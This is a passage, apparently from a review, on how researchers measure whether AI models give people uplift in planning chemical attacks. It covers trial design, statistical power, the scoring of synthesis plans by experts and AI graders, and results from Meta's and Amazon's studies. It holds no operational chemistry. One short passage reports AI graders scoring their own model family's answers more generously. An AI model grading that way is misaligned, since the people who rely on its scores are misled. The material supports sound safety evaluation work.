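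An average can hide large differences between participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, recommends reporting uplift separately for each user group and level of expertise, partly because well-resourced groups may gain less relative to what they can already do. To test whether novices gain more than trained chemists, researchers must compare two uplifts, each estimated from half the sample. Halving the sample doubles the variance of each estimate, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles it again. Detecting a difference between groups as large as the overall uplift therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall uplift itself.

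Skill with AI matters as well as skill in chemistry. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to groups, so the training could not explain a difference between the groups. Use still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes), and heavier users did no better on the task the researchers analysed. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outscored novices who were using them. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 49 percent and assisted novices scored 25 percent. Uplift could therefore grow without any change in the models, as people learn to use them better. A release decision may depend on this later skill, but a trial measures only current skill. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that researchers often confuse how well people use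 AI today with how well they might use it a few years after a model's release.

Effort is harder to equalise than training. A chatbot has no placebo, so participants know which group they are in. Those with the model may try harder because they expect to succeed, and those without it may give up sooner. Expectations also changed during Hong and colleagues' trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people in the internet-only group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it was helping. Kelly and colleagues suggest giving the comparison group the same screen with the AI features disabled, and logging active working time to check whether the groups put in equal effort.

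Most people doing written tasks for Zhang and colleagues earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard question. A bonus would bring participants' motivation closer to that of someone who wants the plan to work, but it would also reward internet-only participants for secretly using a chatbot.

### Time limits, safeguards and model updates

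The uplift a study measures can depend on how much time participants have. If a model only helps people work faster, the time saved raises their scores under a two-hour limit, but the internet-only group may catch up under a two-week limit. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group succeeded at one task about six days sooner, even though its final success rate was not significantly higher. More time can also increase uplift. Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and on most tests, people with AI kept improving while the scores of people without it barely changed, so a shorter study would have measured a smaller effect. Researchers can tell which is happening by scoring participants' plans at several points.

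Researchers leave safeguards on or turn them off depending on what they want to measure. A study with safeguards on measures the help people get from the product as released, while a study with them off measures the help the model could give if the safeguards failed. A null result with safeguards on could mean that the model is weak or that the safeguards work. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which are filters that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards in place, and about 90 percent of their AI users gave no indication of difficulty with them. A study that replaces a dangerous compound with a harmless one like aspirin hardly tests safeguards, because nothing in the task calls for a refusal.

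Models can also change during a study. Hong and colleagues' participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, but only 11 percent of participants used it. If everyone in the assisted group gets the new model at once, the comparison between groups is still fair, but it measures access to a changing set of models instead of one fixed model. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it, the average mixes two treatments. In a before-and-after study, the effect of an update between the two days could be mistaken for a practice effect.

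### Leakage between groups

Even if nobody in the comparison group cheats, the model's help can reach them indirectly, which is called spillover. For example, a student with the model might explain a shortcut to a friend without it. The friend hasn't broken the rules on AI use, but their score rises and the measured uplift shrinks.

Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' devices and on the network, blocked email and messaging apps, and put the two groups in separate rooms. In exit surveys, 4 of the 76 internet-only participants admitted occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change any conclusions. Self-reports may miss some cheating, but these restrictions made it difficult during sessions. Test answers can also leak, and a few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two public tests online. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one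 test and asked participants not to look at the answers for the other.

When people work closely together, researchers can assign whole classes or laboratories, rather than individuals, to a condition. This keeps most shared advice within a group but makes the results less precise, because classmates tend to resemble one another. With classes of *m* students and a correlation of *ρ* between classmates' scores, a study needs 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many people to reach the same precision. For classes of 20 and a correlation of only 0.05, that is 1.95 times as many.

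### Statistical power and null results

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. By convention, researchers usually aim for 80 percent power at the 5 percent significance level. A difference counts as significant at that level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, about half of all studies would miss it, because chance would make their observed differences smaller. To raise the detection rate to 80 percent, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. When scores are equally spread in both groups, this gives

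smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × SD × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where SD is the standard deviation of individual scores and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups. The last column below again assumes a standard deviation of 20 points.

| People per group | Smallest detectable difference, in SDs | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 25 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 8 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 4 |

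With 10 people per group, the exact smallest detectable difference is slightly larger, about 1.3 standard deviations, because researchers also have to estimate the spread from few scores. Enlarging just one group to 100 people lowers it only to 0.93 standard deviations.

A study with 10 people per group could therefore easily miss an uplift of 10 or even 20 points. If it finds a difference of 3 points, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −15 to +21. The result is not significant, but the model could still make people much worse or add 20 points, twice a 10-point threshold. To show that uplift is below 10 points, researchers need the whole interval to lie below 10. For an 80 percent chance of showing this, they need about 63 people per group if the true uplift is zero, and about 250 if it is 5 points.

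Even a trial with 153 people can have low power if success is rare. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were so low that, by their calculation, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The confidence interval for the ratio of success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the main result is compatible with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it to about a quarter.

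The researchers learned more from partial progress. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps they tracked, and a statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI typically multiplied success by about 1.4 (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is better treated as a reason for another trial than as a confirmed effect.

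Small studies can also overestimate uplift. With 10 people per group and the same 20-point spread, a difference has to reach about 17.5 points to be significant. If the true uplift is 5 points, any significant positive result will be at least 3.5 times the true value. When journals and developers publish mainly significant results, readers see these overestimates but not the many studies that found no significant difference.

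According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), earlier biology uplift studies generally found small, statistically insignificant effects or none. It says their samples were small and possibly unrepresentative, and that better models quickly made their results outdated. A more recent study, of systems without the relevant safeguards, found substantial help with tasks standing in for bioweapon acquisition. One simple remedy is to report how large an effect a study could have missed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), an experiment with 200 adults on whether chatbot conversations shift people's values, reports the smallest effect detectable at 80 percent power beside every null result.

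### Advice from practitioners and the 2026 guidelines

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 researchers and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so we can learn little from the interviews about developers' unpublished studies. Fifteen of the 16 studies they discussed were randomised trials, ranging from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000.

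They sorted the difficulties into nine kinds and judged only one to be unique to language models, which is that the model can change during the study without the researchers knowing. Drug trials don't have this problem because the drug stays the same throughout. The choice of comparison group, AI skill, leakage and participants' expectations all have precedents in older trials, but the usual remedies work less well. The remaining difficulties, including recruitment and the choice of realistic tasks, are familiar from other fields.

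Some of the proposed remedies depend on people outside the research team. AI companies could guarantee access to a fixed version of a model throughout a study, and research groups could share libraries of tested tasks. One interviewee proposed using staggered product launches as natural experiments. If a company opens a model to some regions first for technical reasons, researchers can compare regions without taking AI away from anyone. This would suit studies of everyday laboratory work better than tests of weapons risk, which developers want to finish before launch. Another interviewee suggested trying out a study on AI agents first to find faulty tasks cheaply.

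Kelly and colleagues turned similar concerns into 33 guidelines. They recommend that researchers register their plan before collecting data, name one primary outcome, decide in advance how large an effect would matter, and record participants' backgrounds before assigning them to groups. Hong and colleagues ran their trial before these guidelines appeared, but it met several of them. They registered the trial before it began and the detailed analysis plan before learning who was in which group. After the study ended, but still before learning the assignments, they lowered the success threshold for one task. They disclosed the change, so readers can judge whether it was a practical correction or an attempt to improve the result.

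Kelly and colleagues recommend a significance level of 0.5 percent instead of 5 percent for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could mislead a young field. Of their guidelines, this is the most open to dispute in safety work, because a stricter level also makes real effects easier to miss. With 63 people per group, a trial has an 80 percent chance of detecting an uplift of half a standard deviation at the 5 percent level, but only about a 50 percent chance at the 0.5 percent level. That is a serious drawback if the worst error is to overlook a dangerous uplift.

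Larger samples would solve the problem. Kelly and colleagues advise planning for effects of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations, which requires roughly 170 to 300 people per group at their stricter significance level and 80 percent power. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of only 110 people in total. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may struggle with the cost of their guidelines, and nobody has yet tested whether following them produces better studies. They also advise researchers to treat p-values as a matter of degree and to report the effect size with its confidence interval. This adds no expense and shows readers how much uplift is still possible after a null result.

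## How is a synthesis plan judged correct?

An uplift estimate is only as reliable as the scores it is based on, and a synthesis plan is harder to score than an exam answer. Making every compound in a laboratory would be slow and expensive, so researchers usually judge the written plans instead. Chemists had this problem before chatbots, because they wanted to compare computer programs that plan syntheses of ordinary drugs and materials. These programs work backwards from a target compound, and researchers have devised several automatic ways to score the routes they propose.

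### Matching a recorded route

The simplest test is to take a compound that chemists have already made, hide the published route and see whether the program proposes it. Because programs usually return a ranked list, researchers report top-*k* accuracy, the share of compounds for which the published route is among the first *k* suggestions. If the published route comes first for 40 of 100 compounds and second to tenth for another 25, top-1 accuracy is 40 percent and top-10 accuracy is 65 percent. Top-1 accuracy is probably the better guide to what a novice would get from the program, because novices, unlike trained chemists, often can't pick the best of ten suggestions.

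Many studies apply this test to one reaction at a time. *Order Matters in Retrosynthesis* (2026), for example, generated 100 sets of starting molecules for each product, merged the duplicates, ranked the sets by how often they appeared and checked whether the recorded set was near the top. Testing a whole route is much stricter because every reaction has to match.

Similarity measures allow partial credit. Researchers can draw a route as a tree, with the target at the root and the starting materials at the tips, and count how many additions, deletions and replacements it takes to turn one tree into another. This count, called the tree edit distance, can be small even when a plan doesn't work. For example, swapping the two reactions in the oil-of-wintergreen route to aspirin changes the tree very little, but the plan no longer works.

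### Forward prediction and purchasable materials

A program can also propose a good reaction that nobody has recorded. To allow for this, researchers give the proposed starting molecules to a second model that predicts what they will form. If the predicted product is the target, the step passes. The share of steps that pass is called round-trip accuracy.

The verdict is still only a prediction. The forward model used in *DiffER$^2$* (2026) ranks the correct product first for 91 percent of reactions in a standard test set, but the paper warns that it is probably less accurate when checking proposals, because they leave out reagents that it normally receives as input. The check can also be circular. *Single-step Retrosynthesis via Reinforcement Learning from Forward Feedback* (2026) used the same forward model to supply the reward during training and the score afterwards. A program trained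 this way may learn to propose reactions that the forward model wrongly accepts. The paper also reports matches with recorded reactions, which don't depend on the forward model.

Another common measure is whether every branch of a route ends in something a chemist can buy. Researchers have often called a target "solved" when a program finds such a route. Morgunov and Batista (2025), in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis*, prefer the term "stock-termination rate", because reaching purchasable materials doesn't show that the reactions in between would work. On one set of 190 targets, the leading program reached purchasable materials for 73.2 percent but reproduced the recorded route for only 10 percent. One of its "solved" routes combined seven reactants in a single implausible step, a mistake it had copied from the recorded route. A newer program that avoided the mistake got no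 credit.

The result also depends on which compounds count as purchasable. Morgunov and Batista found that the lists used in different studies varied in size more than a thousandfold, and a longer list makes targets easier to "solve". *Solvent* (2026) fixes the list before testing and looks up every program's starting materials in the same way. This makes the programs easier to compare, but a chemist still has to judge whether the reactions would work.

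### Why different routes can all be right

Many compounds, like aspirin, have more than one correct route. Chemists choose between routes by cost, length, safety, yield and how well the reactions scale up, and these aims often conflict. Guo, Kabeshov and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Chemists and AI*, point out that chemists have usually published only one or a few syntheses of a given molecule, and that routes in patents were often developed under time pressure. A recorded route may therefore not be the best way to make the compound.

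Morgunov and Batista noticed that some routes marked wrong were shortened versions of the recorded one, starting from an intermediate that suppliers sell, so they changed their scoring to accept these. They still can't give credit for an entirely new route, which makes one of their main results hard to interpret. AiZynthFinder, a program that searches step by step, matched 75 percent of recorded two-step routes but only 15 percent of five-step ones. DirectMultiStep, which writes out the whole route at once and whose main author is Morgunov, fell from 75 to 52.5 percent. AiZynthFinder may be bad at planning long routes, or it may be finding valid alternatives, since long routes probably have more of them.

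The same difficulty arises with reaction conditions. In *RxnOptBench* (2026), models had to choose combinations of conditions from published tables of results. One model gave 552 answers, 278 of which were not in the tables. The benchmark counts these as misses, but nobody knows how many would have worked.

In an uplift study, scoring plans by whether they match the published route could bias the comparison between groups. Internet-only participants may find that route and copy it, while a model may suggest a sound alternative to the assisted group. The assisted group's plans would then match less often even if they were just as good. *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* (2023) recommends counting how many routes a program can find that share no reactions, and having chemists assess their quality. Chemists can spot a poor overall strategy that automatic measures tend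 to miss, such as adding a protecting group and removing it for no reason.

### How experts grade plans

Expert graders usually rate several qualities separately. Accuracy is whether the chemistry and quantities are right, and completeness is whether the plan leaves anything out. Graders may also estimate how likely a competent chemist is to get the product by following the plan. A plan for aspirin that names the right reaction but never mentions purification could score well for accuracy and badly for completeness.

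Graders also need to agree on what each number means. Guo and colleagues gave chemists a written five-point scale for scoring each reaction in a route. A reaction gets 5 if it is highly likely to succeed, a middling score if the idea is right but needs adjustment or a detour, and the lowest score if it is highly unlikely to work.

Graders tend to agree more on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *SciHazard* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), three doctoral students scored AI answers to 173 safety-test questions from several scientific fields. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), was 0.57 for a single overall score, but 0.81 and 0.77 for two more specific ratings. Synthesis plans differ from these answers, but graders asked only "how good is this plan?" also have to decide for themselves how much each fault matters.

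Graders should not know which group wrote a plan, since a grader who expects the model to help may score the assisted plans more generously. Removing names isn't enough if the assisted plans still read like a chatbot wrote them. Researchers can have all participants fill in the same form, then ask graders to guess which group wrote each plan. If the graders are right much more than half the time, the blinding may have failed, or they may have noticed a real difference in quality.

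*Blind tests of Claude on unpublished total syntheses* (Kamber, 2026) describes an Anthropic test with more limited blinding. Three professors supplied four complex targets, mostly natural products, whose syntheses their laboratories had not yet published. Three Claude models each planned a route to every target without access to the literature, and each professor graded the routes to their own targets without knowing which model had written which. The models could not simply have memorised the laboratories' routes, and the professors could compare the proposals with reactions their groups had tried. But the professors knew that every route came from an AI model, and the set included no routes by human chemists. The blinding therefore makes comparisons between models fairer but doesn't allow a comparison with people. Because only one professor graded each target, it is also impossible to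 tell whether low grades reflect a strict grader or a difficult target.

Averaging several graders' scores reduces the effect of one grader's mistakes. If a single grader's scores have a reliability of 0.57, the average of three graders' scores has a reliability of about 0.80, provided their errors are independent. Adding graders won't correct a mistake they all share, such as a wrong rule learned from the same textbook.

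**Adjudication.** Averaging scores works badly when graders disagree about a serious error. If one gives a plan 5 and another gives it 1, the average of 3 represents neither opinion, and the low score may come from the only grader who noticed that a reaction can't work. If three graders each have an independent 70 percent chance of spotting such an error, a majority will spot it 78 percent of the time, and at least one will spot it 97 percent of the time. But rejecting every plan that draws an objection would be too harsh, because if each grader wrongly objects to 10 percent of sound plans, 27 percent of sound plans will draw at least one objection. A better rule is that after any objection, the graders review the plan together or another expert decides. Researchers should keep the original scores, because scores given after a discussion are no longer independent. Discussion can also come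 earlier, as in *LeMat-Synth* (2025), for which eleven experts annotated 80 published synthesis procedures and discussed the ambiguous cases as a group.

### One wrong step can ruin a plan

A plan can have a high average step score and still fail. If each of ten steps has an independent 95 percent chance of being right, the steps will score 95 percent on average, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent.

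| Chance that each step is right | Whole plan right, 3 steps | Whole plan right, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 70% | 34% | 3% |

Mistakes are not always independent, so when people get 95 percent of steps right on average, the share of ten-step plans that are entirely right can be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. It is 95 percent if 5 percent of people misunderstand the whole problem and get every step wrong while everyone else gets every step right. It falls to 50 percent if no plan has more than one mistake, because the mistakes are then spread across half the plans.

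Uplift can look smaller or larger depending on whether plans are scored by the average share of steps that are right or by whether every step is right. Suppose a plan has ten steps and each is right or wrong independently of the others. A model that raises the chance of getting each step right from 90 to 95 percent adds 5 points to the average but raises the share of fully correct plans from 35 to 60 percent. Raising that chance from 50 to 70 percent adds 20 points to the average but raises the share of fully correct plans only from 0.1 to 3 percent.

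A route can be scored by its weakest step instead of the average of its steps, which can hide a bad one. On a five-point scale, a route with nine steps rated 5 and one rated 1 averages 4.6. A chemist would rather follow a route with ten steps rated 4, even though its average is only 4. Guo and colleagues tried both methods and used the lowest step score when sorting routes into good, plausible and bad.

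Scoring a plan by its weakest step has problems too. A longer plan gives graders more chances to mark a step down unfairly, and a bad step that any chemist would notice and replace does less harm than one that looks convincing. Graders also have to separate decisive errors from harmless ones. A wrong melting point for aspirin might cause confusion at the end, but it wouldn't stop the reaction. Researchers can report both the average score and the share of plans with no decisive error, so that readers can see how many plans would work and how close the others came.

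### Can an AI model do the grading?

Expert grading is slow. Li and colleagues' doctoral students spent an average of 1.47 hours on each answer, plus 0.62 hours for every round of review. If a synthesis plan took as long, three graders would need a combined 440 hours or so to read 100 plans once. An AI grader can read the same plans much faster and more cheaply, and fatigue and boredom don't affect its scores. But it can score the same plan differently on a second run, and if it gets a reaction wrong, it may repeat the mistake across hundreds of plans.

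Agreement between AI graders and people depends heavily on the task. In *ChemOrch* (2025), AI and human graders agreed on up to 99.75 percent of yes-or-no judgements about chemical properties. On general answers that needed a score, the correlation between their scores was 0.796. Raw agreement can mislead when most answers are right, because two graders who each pass 90 percent of answers at random will agree 82 percent of the time. Correlation can also mislead, because an AI grader that scores every plan two points too high can still correlate perfectly with the experts. But in an uplift study, that error would cancel when researchers subtract one group's mean score from the other's.

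The best AI grader of Li and colleagues' safety-test answers reached 0.774 on a measure of agreement whose maximum is 1, compared with 0.848 between the human experts. Guo and colleagues trained a model on 120 synthesis routes that chemists had rated. It put 67 percent of routes in the right category, identifying 86 percent of the bad routes but only 39 percent of the plausible ones. Strategy seems similarly difficult to judge. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025), a review, cites a study in which an AI system's judgements of synthesis strategy agreed with those of independent chemists 71 percent of the time.

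Feasibility may be the hardest quality to grade. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery via Large-Scale Synthesis Dataset and Expert-Level LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), eight materials scientists and a version of GPT-4o scored 20 AI-written synthesis predictions on seven criteria. The model's agreement with the scientists was not statistically significant for feasibility or equipment choice. Twenty predictions could be too few to detect moderate agreement, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

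Newer models still have trouble predicting whether a reaction will work. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) tested 12 models on unpublished results from their own laboratory, covering eight common reaction types. A simple statistical model trained on the laboratory's other results beat every language model on every type, except Claude Opus 5 on one. Most of the models were too optimistic, although the Claude models were not, and longer reasoning did not help much. An overly optimistic model used as a grader is likely to approve steps that would fail.

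Missed errors can make an uplift estimate too low or too high. Suppose 40 percent of assisted plans and 20 percent of internet-only plans would work. If the grader passes all of these but misses the decisive error in 30 percent of the others, the pass rates become 58 and 44 percent, and the measured uplift is 14 points instead of 20. If the assisted plans are more fluent and the grader misses the decisive error in half of the flawed ones, but still in only 30 percent of the flawed internet-only plans, the pass rates become 70 and 44 percent, and the measured uplift is 26 points.

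An AI grader may also give higher scores to text from its own family of models. In *FrontierScience* (2026), a test of research-level science, GPT-5 used ten-point marking schemes to grade answers from several models, including its own. *LeMat-Synth* chose an AI grader by comparing four models' scores with human scores, and guarded against this bias by leaving out cases where a model was grading its own work.

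Researchers can also check an AI grader with answers whose quality they already know. *A Scientific Reasoning Model for Organic Synthesis Procedure Generation* (2025) describes having GPT-5 grade published procedures with harmless changes, such as a different name for the same solvent. These procedures scored 90.5, which the paper calls near-perfect, so even a correct procedure can lose marks for its wording. For an uplift study, a sensible compromise is to have an AI model grade every plan and blinded experts grade a random sample from each group. The sample would show whether the AI grader makes more mistakes on one group's plans than on the other's.

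### What ChemBench adds, and what it leaves out

A chemistry score is hard to interpret without human scores for comparison. ChemBench, a widely used test for language models, has 2,788 question-answer pairs at undergraduate and graduate level, according to *Intern-S1* (2025). In Springer Nature Communities' *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, one of ChemBench's creators recalls that the team did not know whether 20, 50 or 80 percent would be impressive, so they asked other chemists to answer the questions. The team first had to build a website that drew the molecules, because the questions described them in a text code that most chemists find hard to read. Without the drawings, the chemists would have scored lower for reasons unrelated to their knowledge.

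Many of the models beat the chemistry PhD students who took part. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported that models were ahead in every topic but could not reliably reason about chemistry or judge their own answers. The result of such a comparison depends on who takes part and what help they may use. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human comparisons in AI evaluations and found that their methods were generally not rigorous or well documented enough to reliably measure the difference between people and models. Even a rigorous comparison of people with models does not measure how much the models help people.

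The early ChemBench scores are now out of date. *A Cloud-based Multi-Agentic Workflow for Science* (2026) reports that the best model in the original paper, OpenAI's o1, scored 64 percent. *S1-NexusAgent* (February 2026) reported 86.1 percent for a system that combined Claude 4.5 Sonnet with planning and software tools, with 94.4 percent in organic chemistry and 77.2 percent on toxicity and safety. Developers have released several generations of models since then, so today's best systems would probably score higher.

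Newer tests still show uneven results. On the 2025 International Chemistry Olympiad, the best model in *ScienceArena* (2026) scored 48.95 out of 60, well above the gold-medal threshold but below the human winner's 57.1. In November 2026, OpenAI introduced MedChemBench, a test of drug-discovery reasoning, in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* GPT-6.2 Astra scored 84.5 percent overall, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (IT之家, 2026). It scored 95.4 percent on working out molecular structures but only about 50 percent on choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties.

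Planning a route differs from answering questions like these. An exam question tells the chemist what to decide and usually has one correct answer. Someone planning a route has to notice which decisions need making, and each choice limits the others. Even the conditions for a single reaction are harder to choose together than separately. Every model in *RxnOptBench* scored lower when it had to choose all the conditions at once, and the best found the right combination only 36.8 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and practical judgement. Leading models generally did well on questions about molecules' basic properties, but none was significantly better than chance at choosing which of two catalysts would make a reaction work.

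Kamber's test is closer to real planning. All 12 attempts produced a complete route, and two of the three professors compared the work to that of students early in graduate school. The routes to one target, a membrane lipid, were 29 to 35 steps long, and the report lists this length as a weakness. Even if each step had a 98 percent chance of being right, the whole route would have only about a 50 to 56 percent chance of being right.

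## What have studies of people doing chemical tasks found?

Chemistry has far fewer uplift studies than biology. Gupta and colleagues compare their study for Amazon with ten earlier ones, nine of which dealt wholly or mainly with biology. The tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, mixed several CBRN topics and found no significant uplift. They leave out a 2024 study by Meta in which some participants worked on chemical scenarios. Apart from the Meta and Amazon studies, the main public result comes from DualChem, a set of chemistry questions introduced in October 2026 by Scale AI, a data and evaluation company.

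### Meta's study of Llama 3

Before releasing Llama 3, a family of open-weight models, Meta tested whether the models would help people plan a chemical or biological attack. Participants worked in pairs and had six hours to write a fictitious plan. Some pairs had no formal training, while others had some training and practical experience in science or operations. Each pair could use either the web alone or the web plus Llama 3, which could search the web, run code and draw on hundreds of scientific papers that Meta had loaded in advance.

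Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored four stages of every plan for qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and chance of success. They used a Delphi process, in which experts score separately, learn what the others thought and may then change their scores. Meta combined the experts' scores into one score per plan and found no significant uplift, either overall or when it analysed the two kinds of scenario (chemical and biological) or the two model sizes separately. It concluded that releasing Llama 3 carried a low risk of increasing the danger of such attacks.

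The assisted pairs had the preloaded papers as well as the model and still did not score significantly higher, which makes this null result a little more convincing. However, a partner can catch mistakes and suggest ideas much as a model can. Working in pairs may therefore have hidden some of the model's benefit, and someone working alone might have gained more.

Meta used a preliminary study to plan the sample size, but its account omits the number of pairs that took part, their scores and the uncertainty in the difference. The separate chemical result is weaker evidence than the overall one because it comes from only some of the plans. In a hypothetical study with 40 pairs, half of them assisted, researchers could reliably detect an uplift of at least about 0.9 standard deviations. If only 20 of those pairs had chemical scenarios, the chemical uplift would have to be at least about 1.25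 standard deviations to be reliably detected.

Llama 3 is far behind today's models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. Amazon's study also used six-hour sessions, a web-only comparison and expert graders, but Amazon published much more detail about it.

### How the Amazon study worked

Amazon ran its study with Nemesys Insights, whose specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats co-wrote the paper, and published it in July 2026. The researchers invited over 7,000 people, of whom more than 2,000 registered. After checking backgrounds and running the sessions, they had 527 usable "red teams" (in practice, individual participants) across the four domains. The group sizes in the paper add up to 531, which the paper does not explain.

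The chemistry participants had completed at least one college-level course, but no degree or minor, in chemistry or a related subject. Gupta and colleagues reasoned that people with no training could not act on a model's instructions, while people with more training might not need them. The results therefore apply to a fairly narrow group of novices.

Everyone in the chemistry part of the study worked on the same scenario, in one of three groups.

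| Group | People | First day (six hours) | Second day (four hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossover | 45 | Planned with a search engine | Revised the plan with the model |
| Control only | 47 | Planned with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Treatment only | 45 | Planned with the model | Did not take part |

To estimate generative uplift, the researchers compared the 45 plans from the treatment group with the 92 first-day plans from the other two groups. To estimate revisionist uplift, they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with the same people's first-day plans. Nobody used the model first and then worked without it, so this was not a full crossover study, despite the group's name.

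The paper describes the study as a randomised trial, but its account of how people were placed in groups mentions only an attempt to balance their experience with language models. It is also unclear whether people with the model could search the web. Those without the model had a search engine "instead", which could mean that those with the model had no web search. If so, the study compared the model with web search, and people with both might have done better than people with only one.

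Across the four domains, participants held 6,829 conversations with the model while producing about 350 assisted plans, or roughly 19 conversations per plan. A lack of use therefore does not explain the chemistry result, unless the chemistry participants used the model far less than the others did.

The researchers had everyone fill in the same form in the first person and future tense to hide from graders which plans involved the model. Facilitators also removed accidental clues, such as a remark about what the model had told the participant. These precautions are sensible, but the paper reports no test of whether graders could still guess which plans were assisted.

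Twelve technical experts graded the chemistry plans, and 32 operational experts graded plans in all four domains. Technical experts judged the science, while operational experts judged the rest of the plan, including whether security forces would interrupt it. Two experts of each kind read every plan. If their scores differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or 30 points on a percentage scale, another expert also scored the plan.

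The researchers then averaged all the scores, which can leave a serious error partly hidden even after a third expert has confirmed it.

The graders also followed an instruction not to penalise short notes if they were fairly sure the writer could have added detail with more time. This makes sense because a real planner might have months. It also removes one advantage of a chatbot, its ability to quickly write a long plan that looks complete. A study that rewarded length would probably have found more uplift.

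### The test for material uplift

Gupta and colleagues set the rule for material uplift before the study. At least one technical or operational measure had to show a statistically significant gain of at least 10 percent of its scale in both the generative and the revisionist comparisons.

The researchers tested significance at the 5 percent level, with a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons. Without a correction, 20 independent tests of a useless model would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The correction divides the 5 percent by the number of tests, so each of 20 tests would have to reach 0.25 percent. They used Wilcoxon tests, which rank the scores or the changes in them and so are less sensitive to a few extreme values than a comparison of averages.

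Requiring both kinds of uplift reduces false alarms but could miss a real danger. Someone who has a model would probably use it from the start, so they may not care whether it can also improve a plan written without it. In at least one domain, which the paper does not name, the two comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions. Under the rule, a large gain for people starting from scratch would not count as material if people revising a plan got worse.

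The required gain of 10 percentage points is also hard to reach when success is rare. Technical experts estimated that chemistry plans written with the model from the start had, on average, a 12 percent chance of carrying out the attack as intended. The web-only plans would have had to average 2 percent or less for the gain to be large enough.

### What the chemistry results were

The study had several criteria besides material uplift. The researchers would have declared overall uplift only if the model had exceeded all of them.

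| Criterion | Threshold | Chemistry result | Exceeded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift | Significant gain of at least 10% of the scale in both comparisons | No technical uplift, some operational revisionist uplift | No |
| Expert-level instruction | At least 10% of rated work | 69% | Yes |
| Interactive technical instruction | More than 70% of assisted plans | 97.8% | Yes |
| Chance of carrying out the attack | At least 55% | 11% | No |
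| Chance of mass casualties | At least 3% | 11% | Yes |

The model produced expert-level work but did not measurably improve the science in people's plans. These results are compatible because the 69 percent figure doesn't compare people who used the model with those who had only the web. Experts rated only the work done with the model, using a four-point scale on which the top two levels counted as expert and "near expert" meant roughly a PhD student or teaching assistant. If 65 percent of the web-only group's work would also have reached expert level, the model would have added only 4 percentage points.

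A plan can still be likely to fail even with good instruction, because every stage has to work. The technical experts gave the assisted chemistry plans an average 11 percent chance of leading to a successful attack. A plan with five independent stages, each with a 64 percent chance of working, would have about the same chance.

Results from the other domains also suggest that expert ratings predict uplift poorly. The share of expert-level work was 68 percent in the radiological domain, almost the same as in chemistry, but the study found material uplift only in the radiological domain. Gupta and colleagues call expert-level instruction "a baseline capability, not a differentiator". That seems right for their 10 percent threshold, which all four domains exceeded.

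The test for interactive instruction was even easier to pass. A conversation counted if one response contained a word associated with instructions, such as "steps", and a technical word, such as "gram", so a conversation about baking bread could pass. The 97.8 percent result shows that participants got practical, scientific-sounding answers, but not that the answers were correct or useful.

### Did the model help, or did the extra day?

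The only positive chemistry finding was that operational scores rose when people revised their plans with the model. This comparison was the most likely to exaggerate the model's effect, because no group revised its plans without it. By the end of the second day, the crossover group had worked for ten hours instead of six.

The average ratings for the two assisted groups give a hint. Both groups had used the model by the time they finished.

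| Chemistry rating | Model from the start | Plan revised with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts, chance of carrying out the attack | 12% | 11% |
| Operational experts, chance of carrying out the attack | 17% | 28% |
| Technical experts, chance of mass casualties | 12% | 11% |
| Operational experts, chance of mass casualties | 16% | 23% |

Operational experts gave the revised plans an 11-point higher chance of being carried out, while technical experts saw almost no difference. Both groups had access to the model, so access alone can't explain the operational gap. Extra time could explain it, as could the order of work, since people who struggle with a problem first may ask a chatbot better questions. Chance differences between the groups could also explain it, but this is less likely because the operational ratings for carrying out the attack followed the same pattern in the biological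 and radiological domains.

The missing comparison matters less for the finding of no technical uplift. Participants had four more hours as well as the model, and the extra time should have made uplift easier to find, unless they were too tired or bored to do better on the second day.

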